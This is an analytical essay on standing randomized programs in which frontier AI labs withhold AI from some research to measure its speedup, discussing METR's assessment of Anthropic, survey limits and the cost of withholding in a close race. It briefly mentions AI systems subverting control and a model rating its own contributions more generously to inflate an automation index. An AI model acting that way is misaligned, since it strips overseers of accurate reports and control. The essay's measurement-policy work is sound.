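# Keeping AI Withholding Programs Running While Frontier Labs Race

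## What a standing AI withholding program is

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now use those models in their own research. An AI withholding program measures how much this speeds up the research. The lab randomly picks some of its research work for researchers to do without AI tools, and compares it with the rest, which they do with the tools as usual. Most experiments of this kind run for some weeks or months and produce one estimate. A standing program has no end date and continues from one generation of models to the next, so the lab always has a current estimate.

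Two quantities describe such a program. The withheld share, written f, is the fraction of the lab's research work that researchers must do without AI at any time. The speedup, written s, is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Suppose that tasks take 12 hours on average without AI and 8 hours with it. The speedup is then 12/8 = 1.5. (Some studies give the change in time instead, here 8/12 − 1, a fall of a third. It is the same result.)

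The running example is an invented lab with 1,000 researchers and a withheld share of 5%, so about 50 researchers' worth of work goes on without AI at any moment. If everyone works 40 hours a week, that is 2,000 hours a week, enough to finish about 167 of the 12-hour tasks.

### Why chance has to pick the work

Labs already hold a great deal of data on how their researchers use AI, but usage data can't be used to measure how much time AI saves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily use of AI in October 2026 at $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. A researcher who spent that much may have saved a week or an hour. Measures of output have the same limit. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, studied 41 collaborators on the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of their working days that reached at least 12 hours'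 worth of effort rose from 7.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calls this suggestive but short of causal evidence, because it doesn't know how long the work would have taken an engineer without AI.

Comparing the tasks that researchers chose to do with AI against those they chose to do by hand is not a reliable way to measure the speedup, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the lab's tasks are routine, taking 9 hours without AI and 6 with it, and half are hard, taking 15 and 10. The averages are 12 and 8, as before, and the speedup is 1.5 on every task. If researchers use AI only for the routine tasks, the comparison is 15 hours without AI against 6 with it, an apparent speedup of 2.5. If they use AI only for the hard tasks, the comparison is 9 hours against 10, and AI seems to slow people down.

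A lottery removes this problem because it assigns tasks regardless of difficulty. Apart from luck, which matters less as the number of tasks grows, both groups get the same mix of routine and hard work and of everything else that affects time, including factors nobody recorded. In the language of potential outcomes, every task has two completion times, T₀ without AI and T₁ with it, and the lab only ever observes one of them. When chance decides which one, each group's average time is an unbiased estimate of the average for all the tasks under that group's condition, and the ratio of the two averages estimates s = E[T₀]/E[T₁]. Researchers must define each task before the draw, since AI can change what people count as one task.

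Before-and-after comparisons have a different weakness, because they mix the effect of AI with the effects of other changes. Suppose a task took 12 hours last year, before researchers had AI, and takes 6 hours now, but the lab has also bought a faster computing cluster. If the task takes 9 hours this year when AI is withheld, then AI accounts for only a factor of 9/6 = 1.5 of the twofold speedup, and the remaining factor of 12/9 = 1.33 came from other changes.

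Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to separate acceleration from attribution. Acceleration is the rate at which a lab's models improve now divided by the rate in an earlier period, whatever the cause. Attribution is the part of that acceleration due to AI, as distinct from more compute, more staff or better data. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express (2026), in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reported the main result, an acceleration of 1.9 in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety rules cover both whether progress has doubled in speed and whether AI is plausibly the reason.

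METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and judged that AI caused most of it. Outsiders can do little to check that judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

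Asking the researchers does not settle it either. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People can be badly wrong about this, even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had added 19%.

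A withholding program would not produce the attribution on its own. If researchers finish their tasks 1.5 times as fast but wait just as long for computers to run their experiments, the lab's models will improve less than 1.5 times as fast. Calculating the attribution from the speedup also requires an estimate of how researchers' time and computing power combine to produce better models. But any such calculation needs s as an input, and ordinary records do not contain it.

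### What the lab has to decide

The first decision is the unit that the lottery assigns. Four are plausible.

| Unit | In the 1,000-researcher lab | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Researchers register tasks, and the lottery picks enough of them to fill 5% of working time | Many observations, and the same people work both ways | Researchers can keep tasks they dread doing by hand off the list |
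| Person | 50 researchers go without AI for, say, three months | Nobody can steer particular tasks out of the draw | Few observations, and people may refuse or quit |
| Team | Five teams of ten go without AI | Close colleagues work under the same rule | Very few observations, from teams that differ a lot |
| Week | Each researcher draws two or three weeks a year without AI | The burden falls evenly | Researchers can put work off until the week is over |

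Neither randomizing tasks nor randomizing developers is clearly better. After developers in a later trial kept some tasks out of the randomization, METR (2026) considered randomizing whole developers instead. It concluded that this would reduce selection bias in the tasks but increase it in the participants, and would make a real effect harder to detect.

A recent experiment outside the labs gives some idea of how assignment by person works. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and logged violations. Of those in the 14-day group who finished the study, 81% complied. Employees chosen by lottery in the middle of a project might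 well comply less than these paid volunteers did.

The participants also said that they had asked other people for help with tasks they used to give to AI. In a lab, these would be colleagues who still have AI. The researcher without AI would then get its help indirectly, which shortens the withheld tasks, and the colleague would lose time, which lengthens the others. Both effects make the measured speedup smaller than the true one. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience of such trials, lists this kind of interference among the problems that standard remedies don't adequately address. Assigning whole teams reduces it, since people mostly turn to their teammates, but leaves only five teams to compare.

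The lab must then define "no AI", because AI is now part of search engines, code editors and the systems that monitor training runs. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs. A lab that withholds AI from an experiment has to decide beforehand whether a person must also monitor the run.

Withholding only the newest model disrupts work less, which would appeal to a lab in a hurry, because nobody has to go back to working without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, and eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8. The pilot covered only one task, so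 the number may not carry over to other research.

However, it measures only the current model's improvement over the previous one. Say the 12-hour task takes 10 hours with the previous model and 8 hours with the current one. Withholding only the current model adds 2 hours per task instead of 4, and gives a speedup of 10/8 = 1.25. To recover the full 1.5, the lab has to multiply by the 12/10 = 1.2 that it measured a generation earlier. This works only if researchers are still doing the same tasks, and often they are not. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of engineers who built simple web-page components by hand until Claude Sonnet 3.5 largely automated that work, then moved on to other things.

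Software companies that test AI features on their customers have the same difficulty. tianpan.co's *The Missing Arm* (2026), an engineer's blog post, describes how a team tests a new feature once against no feature, then tests each new version only against the last. Eighteen months later, nobody knows what the AI contributes. A lab could guard against this by splitting its withheld share. The example lab might withhold only the newest model from 4% of the work and all AI from another 1%, which would still leave around 33 tasks a week done without AI.

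The measured uplift also depends on which tasks count. METR's May 2026 note *Task Substitution and Uplift* distinguishes the uplift from AI on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work, and shows that these can differ substantially once people change what they work on. A lottery over the tasks that researchers register today measures something close to the uplift on new tasks. Nobody would have attempted some of those tasks without AI, and a large speedup on them may add little value.

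### Why the program has no end date

A lab doesn't need to keep the program running to get a precise estimate, because thirteen weeks of data would be precise enough for most purposes. Suppose that about two thirds of tasks take between 0.4 and 2.7 times as long as a typical one, and that tasks are independent of each other. If the true speedup were 1.5, a single week of draws in the example lab would place it between about 1.3 and 1.75, with 95% confidence. Thirteen weeks would narrow that range to between 1.44 and 1.57.

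By then, the lab may be using a different model. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and the productivity gains its staff reported doubled within a few months. A study begun in June and reported in October could easily describe tools researchers had already dropped. In a post on lessons from a biology trial in the summer of 2025, METR (2026) also says that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles.

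Labs know how to run single trials. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports one with 52 developers, in which AI assistance lowered comprehension test scores. A lab could repeat such studies, and the LessWrong post proposes roughly that, with about 50 tasks every few months costing perhaps $10,000 for each new model. But someone has to decide to start each repetition, usually just after a new model has arrived and everyone wants to use it, whereas in a standing program the draw continues unless someone decides to stop it. If a lab skips a round, it cannot find out later how long that period's work would have taken by hand.

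Even when a program runs without a break, its results are not fully comparable over time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that human performance is harder to reproduce than AI performance, so trial results from different years may not be comparable. Researchers who seldom work without AI may also get slower at it. If the 12-hour tasks start to take 13 hours for this reason, the measured speedup rises from 1.5 to about 1.6 even though the AI has not improved. Two of the remedies that Paskov and colleagues collected would suit a standing program well. The lab can keep fixed snapshots of model versions, so that it knows exactly which version each result refers to. It can also release each new model in phases, starting with randomly chosen researchers, which lets it compare the new model with the old one with little extra work.

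Chan and colleagues rate trials that compare people with and without AI as moderately feasible, far below staff surveys, partly because skilled participants are expensive to recruit. A frontier lab already employs such people, so the main burden would be lost research time.

No frontier lab appears to have announced a standing withholding program as of December 4, 2026, although one could be running a program without saying so. The published measurements are of other kinds. OpenAI reports usage, survey results and its agents' success rate, which rose from 23% to 46% between March and October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data, and McCandlish said on November 5 that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

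### What a close race does to it

A race between labs is close when they are near enough that each believes a delay of weeks could lose it the lead. This belief matters more than the real gap, which no lab can observe because a rival's best models may be unreleased. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration, for example, were all internal. A delay also sets a lab back further when progress is faster. If models improve at twice the old rate, a lab that loses a month falls behind by what used to be two months of progress. Labs already guard information with competition in mind. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to remove material "that could accelerate other AI developers".

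Many safety measures cost money, which a rich lab can spare, but a withholding program takes research time, which is the lab's scarcest resource in a close race. Each withheld task also wastes more time as AI gets better. At a speedup of 1.5, doing the 12-hour task by hand wastes 4 hours. At a speedup of 3 it wastes 8, and outsiders would particularly want to see measurements from a lab whose AI triples the speed of its research.

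Pressure would come from inside the lab too. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. A research lead who values the tools that highly would have a strong reason to ask for an exemption, meaning permission to use AI on work that the lottery had assigned to be done without it.

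## Who would use the results, and for which decisions

A lab should give up research time to measure its speedup from AI only if the result could change someone's decision. The lab's leaders, safety teams and other staff might use the result, as might outside evaluators, governments, investors, forecasters and rival labs. They all already have numbers that are easier to obtain, so the value of a withholding program depends on how far those numbers fall short of what they need.

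### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is probably the most thorough attempt to measure what AI does for a frontier lab's research without withholding AI from anyone. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units used to meter AI use). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors.) Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, headcount, internal surveys,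 lines of code and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

The main result is an acceleration of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8), which compares two growth rates on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. At that rate, the company made roughly two years of its earlier progress in one. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and was 1.4 when every developer's models were included. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

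Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's number is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR judged overall that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast.

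METR then estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It had ruled out training compute as a cause, and interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. If the estimate means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR called the 80% highly uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

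It is hard to rule out other causes from a benchmark trend alone. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had accelerated earlier, and this seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A new training method can therefore speed up the trend much as AI systems doing research would. METR had a great deal of evidence about Anthropic, but none of it came from an experiment that randomly assigned the same kind of work to be done with or without AI.

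The staff's own estimate of a 12-fold gain is the largest number in the assessment and has the weakest support. It came from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

In return for the access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material, and it disclosed both. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he said that what drives the speedup is commercially sensitive and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would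 worsen the risks that METR is worried about.

Neither reason applies strongly to a withholding result. A competitor who sees a speedup of 1.5 learns how much AI helps, but not which methods or tools produce the speedup. A lab could publish the speedup, the number of tasks and the lottery rules while keeping all its research methods secret. Readers would then depend less on an evaluator's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

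### The other cheap measures

Anthropic publishes an index of how far AI has automated its research. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of this work. Claude also did most of the rating for the index. A new version of Claude that rated its own contributions more generously would raise the index even if nobody worked faster.

Even a perfectly accurate rating of Claude's share of the work would not be enough to calculate the speedup. If Claude's 26% took researchers no time and they did the other 74% at the old speed, the speedup would be 1/0.74, or 1.35. There would be no speedup if checking Claude's work took as long as doing it by hand, and the speedup could be far above 1.35 if Claude also helped with the other 74%.

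OpenAI's usage report of 6 September 2026 instead gives an amount of work, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If each agent-workday replaced a full day of a researcher's work, a researcher with agents would get through about 4.1 days' work in a day. If only a tenth of the agents' work was something a person would otherwise have done, the figure would be about 1.3. The ratio helps track how heavily OpenAI relies on agents, but it does not narrow down the speedup much.

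Staff surveys are the cheapest option, and evaluators have criticized them most harshly. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey behind the argument provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because calibrated answers are known to be hard to get.

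METR (2026) has since run its own survey, which it describes as larger and more detailed than those Anthropic used. METR asked respondents about the value of AI in three ways, how they divide their working time, and how much they would want to be paid to give up their tools. Asking in several ways can expose inconsistent answers, but respondents don't know how long the work would have taken without AI, so the survey can't measure that.

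Experience does not seem to correct the error. The developers in the trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues expected AI to cut their time by 24%, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. After 246 tasks, they had barely lowered that estimate, even though AI had slowed them down.

Some researchers have tried to estimate AI's effect on productivity from output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, combined this with standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The result assumes that a line of code today is as good and as concise as a line was before 2025, which a withholding program could check. If the tasks in the lottery took three times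 as many lines with AI as by hand, the eightfold rise would shrink to 2.7-fold.

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, including randomized comparisons. They call staff surveys and tests of AI on research tasks the most straightforward ways for a company to learn whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and warn that randomized comparisons need "significantly more effort". Headcount, the distribution of compute and the share of spending that goes to capital are relatively easy to track. Among measures of oversight, Chan and colleagues rate looking back at how well human review worked as the most laborious.

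The metrics they recommend to governments and third parties include no randomized comparisons. However, the comparisons they have in mind are separate trials rather than standing programs. A standing program spreads the setup work over many quarters, but it loses research time in every quarter.

### What a withholding result would add

A lottery would give all these users a causal estimate of the speedup, s, for the tasks in the draw, which none of the easier measures provides. That estimate would also limit what people can plausibly claim about attribution. Suppose that, with computing power fixed, the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' effective labour raised to a power a. A speedup of s then multiplies the pace by sᵃ. If a is 0.5, for example, doubling the labour raises the pace by 41%.

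| Measured speedup (s) | Pace if a = 0.3 | Pace if a = 0.5 | Pace if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

METR's 80% figure implies that AI raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If a is 0.5, that pace would require a speedup of about 3. If a lottery at Anthropic measured a speedup of 1.5, the 80% figure would look too high for any value of a up to 1, unless something the lottery doesn't measure made up the difference. A true speedup of 12 would have produced much more acceleration than METR measured, unless a were only about 0.2.

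Researchers already used some AI between March 2024 and October 2025, so the relevant quantity is the rise in s since that baseline period. Nobody can measure the old value now, but a program that had been running since 2024 would have recorded it.

The lottery takes AI away from one task while everyone else keeps using it, so the researcher working by hand still builds on code and results that colleagues produced with AI. It therefore doesn't measure how much further that researcher would slow down if the whole company lost AI. The table also leaves out delays that affect the whole lab, such as the extra time managers need to choose among more results.

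A lottery over people's tasks would also miss fully autonomous work, which is a bigger gap. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, so for now the lottery would cover the main source of speedup. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. If an agent chooses and runs its own experiment overnight, there is no researcher's task to assign to be done by hand. The lab could switch off autonomous agents for randomly chosen projects, but it would have few projects to compare, and a result from one project often helps the others.

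HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that in Anthropic's August 2025 survey of its own staff, 27% of the work done with Claude's help consisted of tasks that would otherwise not have been done. If the lottery makes someone do such a task by hand, the hours they spend are not hours that AI saves the lab, because without AI nobody would have spent them.

### Lab leaders and safety teams

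The lab's leaders can use withholding results to decide how to divide money between people, computing power and AI. With AI, a researcher does s days of manual work in a day, so AI adds s − 1 days of work. If a day of research is worth w to the lab and a day's AI use costs c, the AI pays for itself when (s − 1) × w is greater than c.

If c is $2,400, the list price of what the median OpenAI researcher uses in a day, and we assume w is $4,000, the break-even speedup is 1.6. Knowing s to within 10% would usually be enough to tell whether the lab is above or below break-even.

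In a close race, though, leaders will value a day of research much more highly. At $10,000 a day, the break-even falls to 1.24, and hardly any plausible result would lead them to buy less AI. For the choices they face most often, such as which model to give to which team, a randomized phased release would be enough, and it costs far less than making people work without AI.

A withholding result would help a lab's leaders most if it didn't match the pace at which the models were improving. If tasks went three times as fast with AI but the models improved no faster than before, something else would be limiting progress, probably computing power, and the lab should spend its money there. But a lab can often see a queue for its computers without running an experiment, so the people with the power to start a withholding program have fairly little use for it themselves.

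Safety teams need the results more. They have to decide whether human review is keeping up with AI output, and whether to ask for more staff and compute. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety progress is harder to measure. If so, safety work falls behind even when nobody cuts its budget.

Estimating the difference between the speedups in safety and in other research takes more data than estimating either one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 researchers in the example lab work on safety. With a withheld share of 5%, they would complete about 17 tasks a week without AI. Three months of draws could distinguish a speedup of 1.3 in safety from one of 1.6 elsewhere, but distinguishing 1.4 from 1.5 would take around a year. The lab could get the answer sooner by withholding AI from more of the safety work, though that would slow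 the research it is worried about.

Surveys are a weak substitute here because safety and capabilities researchers may misjudge their own speed in different ways. Separate results for each group would be a safety team's best reason to support the program.

### Outside evaluators and governments

Evaluators decide whether to endorse what a lab claims about itself. The most important claims concern acceleration thresholds, the levels of AI-caused research speed-up at which a lab's published safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or reporting. Anthropic's estimate in August 2026 was very close to such a threshold. Its public risk report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the central estimate was just below double. In that version, a speed-up of more than double seemed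 plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

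No withholding program could settle a case like that just by measuring the speedup more precisely. Under the earlier assumptions about how task times vary, the example lab would need about 100 weeks of draws to distinguish a speedup of 1.97 from one of 2, and it would have replaced the model several times by then. The acceleration also depends on the exponent a. At a speedup of 3, the table gives accelerations from 1.4 to 2.2 depending on a, so halving the error in the speedup s would hardly narrow that range.

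An evaluator is better served by a rough estimate of s that a lab cannot easily distort, and accuracy to within 10% either way would be enough. In the example lab, a withheld share of 1% would give that accuracy within three months. If the true speedup were 1.5, the interval would run from about 1.36 to 1.65. It would be somewhat wider in practice, because tasks by the same researcher tend to be similar. For this use, at least, the lab could run the program at a fifth of the size assumed so far.

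Less expensive measures don't give evaluators the same evidence. Benchmarks show whether progress has sped up, and usage data show whether AI is plausibly the reason, but evaluators still have to judge whether AI caused the speedup. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR already has access at Anthropic close to that of an employee. That access should put METR in a good position to check that the lab ran a lottery honestly.

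Governments make slower and less fine-grained decisions. Chan and colleagues give three examples: what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set thresholds to match the actual pace of automation. An official choosing among these needs to know whether the speedup is closer to 1.2x, 2x or 5x, and whether it is rising.

A less demanding measure would be enough for much of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on the distribution of compute, capital's share of research spending, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subverted control, possibly as confidential totals for the whole industry. A regulator can request these figures from every lab without telling any lab how to organize its research.

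The exception is a rule that takes effect when the speed-up from AI reaches a particular level. A regulator could not enforce such a rule using staff surveys, because a company could get the answer it wanted by changing the questions. The regulator would have to accept the company's judgment, appoint an evaluator to judge independently, or require something like a withholding program. So far there has been little demand for any of this in the United States. KSL notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and thezvi proposes that Congress look at the unredacted METR report, by subpoena if necessary.

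### Investors and forecasters

Investors have to decide what a lab is worth. This became pressing in November 2026, when KSL reported that Anthropic planned to go public later that month, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever. A lab whose AI makes its research much faster might take a lasting lead over its rivals. But if every lab has tools that double the speed of its research, none gains an advantage from them, so an investor would need to compare speedups across labs, and one lab's program cannot provide that comparison.

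Investors can learn most of what they care about better from revenue, spending and published benchmark results. They could use a withholding result mainly to check a company's claims. If a lab told them that AI made its staff 12 times as productive, a randomized estimate of even 2 or 3 times would be reason to discount the claim. A single trial would reveal a difference that large, so investors would not need a standing program.

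Forecasters have a much stronger interest in one, because their models of how soon AI might build its own successors depend on how much AI speeds up research now and how quickly that speedup is growing. They have had little reliable evidence on either. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Experts have also overestimated the speedup. Before Becker, Rush and colleagues published their trial, economists had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine-learning specialists had predicted 38%.

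People are tempted to extrapolate from the measures that are easy to collect. Thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts like the AI 2027 scenario badly overestimate what AI can do in real research. His evidence is internal data from OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts imply. He used little data from Anthropic because the company has not released the same detail.

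A series of withholding results would be more direct evidence in this dispute than another benchmark. Forecasters need the trend, and with a withheld share of 5%, the example lab could detect a change of about 6% from one quarter to the next, such as a rise from 1.5 to 1.6. Benchmarks can't replace these results because, as Epoch AI points out, tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. But forecasters can't make a lab run the program, and they can't use results that the lab doesn't share.

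### Staff and rival labs

Researchers at the lab could use the results to decide which tasks to hand to AI, which skills to keep up and perhaps whether the job still suits them. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in 2025 and interviewed 53 staff in depth. Many worried about losing deeper coding skills, and most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

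People would have to time far too many of their own tasks to measure their speedup from AI themselves. Someone who tossed a coin to decide which of the 12-hour tasks to do with AI and which by hand, and did 20 each way, would need ten weeks. If the true speedup were 1.5, the measured speedup could easily fall anywhere between 0.8 and 2.8.

Pooling everyone's tasks solves this. After a quarter, the example lab could sort its 2,000 or so withheld tasks into ten types and estimate the speedup for each to within about 15%. Staff might then learn that AI halves the time it takes to write data pipelines but does not speed up diagnosing a failed training run. They do not need monthly updates, and one large trial for each major model would serve them almost as well as a standing program. But they must do the withheld tasks by hand, and sharing results by task type would at least give them something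 in return.

Rival labs would read the number too. A lab that learned that a competitor's researchers worked three times as fast with AI might buy more computing power, use its own agents more widely or spend less time on testing. If the number were low, the lab might feel less pressure to do these things. Labs need only rough information for these decisions, and they already get some of it from model releases, published usage figures and people who change jobs.

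Rivals are the only users who could use the result to hurt the lab that paid for it. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive metrics only with a select group, such as auditors and key government officials. This would hide the speedup from competitors, but also from forecasters, investors and the public. A lab could instead publish each result six months late, when its researchers have moved on to a newer model. Forecasters could then still follow the trend, and rivals would learn only how fast the lab was six months earlier.

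## What withholding costs a lab in a close race

The main loss from a withholding program is the research the lab would otherwise have finished. Suppose all work is equally valuable and the lab's output is the sum of what its researchers produce. If an hour of work with AI produces one unit, and the same work takes s times as long without AI, then an hour without AI produces 1/s units. When researchers spend a fraction f of their time on withheld work, average output per hour falls from 1 to (1 − f) + f/s, so the lab loses a fraction f(1 − 1/s) of its output.

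The example lab does 50 researchers' worth of work without AI. At a speedup of 1.5, about 33 researchers could do that work with AI. The lab therefore loses the output of about 17 people, or 1.7% of its total, which is about 1.5 days of research in a 91-day quarter.

| Speedup (s) | Output lost at f = 5% | Days lost per quarter at f = 5% | Days lost per quarter at f = 1% | Days lost if the lottery picks 5% of tasks, not 5% of time |
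|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.3 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 3.4 | 0.7 | 11.9 |
| 12 | 4.6% | 4.2 | 0.8 | 32.3 |

The loss can never exceed f, since at worst the 50 people produce nothing. A lab with a withheld share of 5% therefore loses at most about 4.6 days a quarter, however good AI becomes.

This limit only holds if the lab fixes the share of working time that withholding covers. If it instead requires researchers to do one task in 20 by hand, those tasks take up a growing share of their time as AI improves. At a speedup of 12, they would fill 39% of working hours, and the lab would lose a third of its output. A rule written as a percentage of tasks could therefore seem harmless in its first year but slow the lab too much to sustain two models later.

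Labs in a close race fear delays of weeks. A program that withholds 5% delays a lab by less than a week in any one quarter, but the delay adds up if the program keeps running. Over a year, it reaches 6 days at a speedup of 1.5 and 17 days at a speedup of 12, slightly longer than the two weeks for which OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026. Withholding 1% for a full year delays a lab by less than four days at any speedup.

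Research tasks differ in value. A lottery draws important and trivial tasks alike, so these differences don't change the average loss. But if a few tasks produce most of the value, the loss will vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

### Which speedup belongs in the formula

Estimates of the speedup at a single company can differ several-fold. In the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that technical staff put their own productivity gain at about 4 times on average. In a response titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guesses a speedup of about 1.55 times for the company as a whole and 1.75 for research engineering alone. Redwood's figure is how much faster every employee would have to work, with no AI at all, for the company to be as well off as it is now. By October, the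 staff's estimate for Anthropic's best internal model had risen to 12 times.

Both kinds of estimate can be right, because AI speeds up only part of the job. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts that stay slow limit the overall speedup. Even a hundredfold speedup in some parts of research might barely raise the overall pace. If AI makes 40% of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is 1/(0.6 + 0.4/12), or about 1.6.

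The right figure depends on how the lab runs the lottery. If it draws single tasks, and most of these are coding, the researcher has to do that task by hand and the large individual figure applies. A researcher who goes without AI for three months can spend more of that time planning experiments or interpreting results, where AI helps less, so the loss is closer to the company-wide figure.

At a withheld share of 5%, a lab with a speedup of 1.55 loses 1.6 days a quarter, and a lab with a speedup of 12 loses 4.2. The loss grows by a factor of only 2.6 as the speedup grows by a factor of almost eight. A lab can therefore budget time for a program before it knows its speedup, provided the formula's other assumptions hold.

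### When computing power is the limit

In the formula, a percentage loss of researchers' output slows progress by the same percentage. But progress also depends on computing power, which withholding does not reduce. If the pace is proportional to effective labour raised to the power *a*, as in the previous section, a small percentage loss of labour slows progress by *a* times that percentage.

There are at least three ways to estimate a. Redwood Research uses 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labour. Anthropic implied a much lower value. It estimated that the fourfold productivity gain raised its overall pace by a factor of less than 2, partly because of compute, and that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times as large. A 40-fold gain that doubles the pace puts a at about 0.19. Redwood strongly disagrees and thinks a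 fivefold gain, approximately, would be enough.

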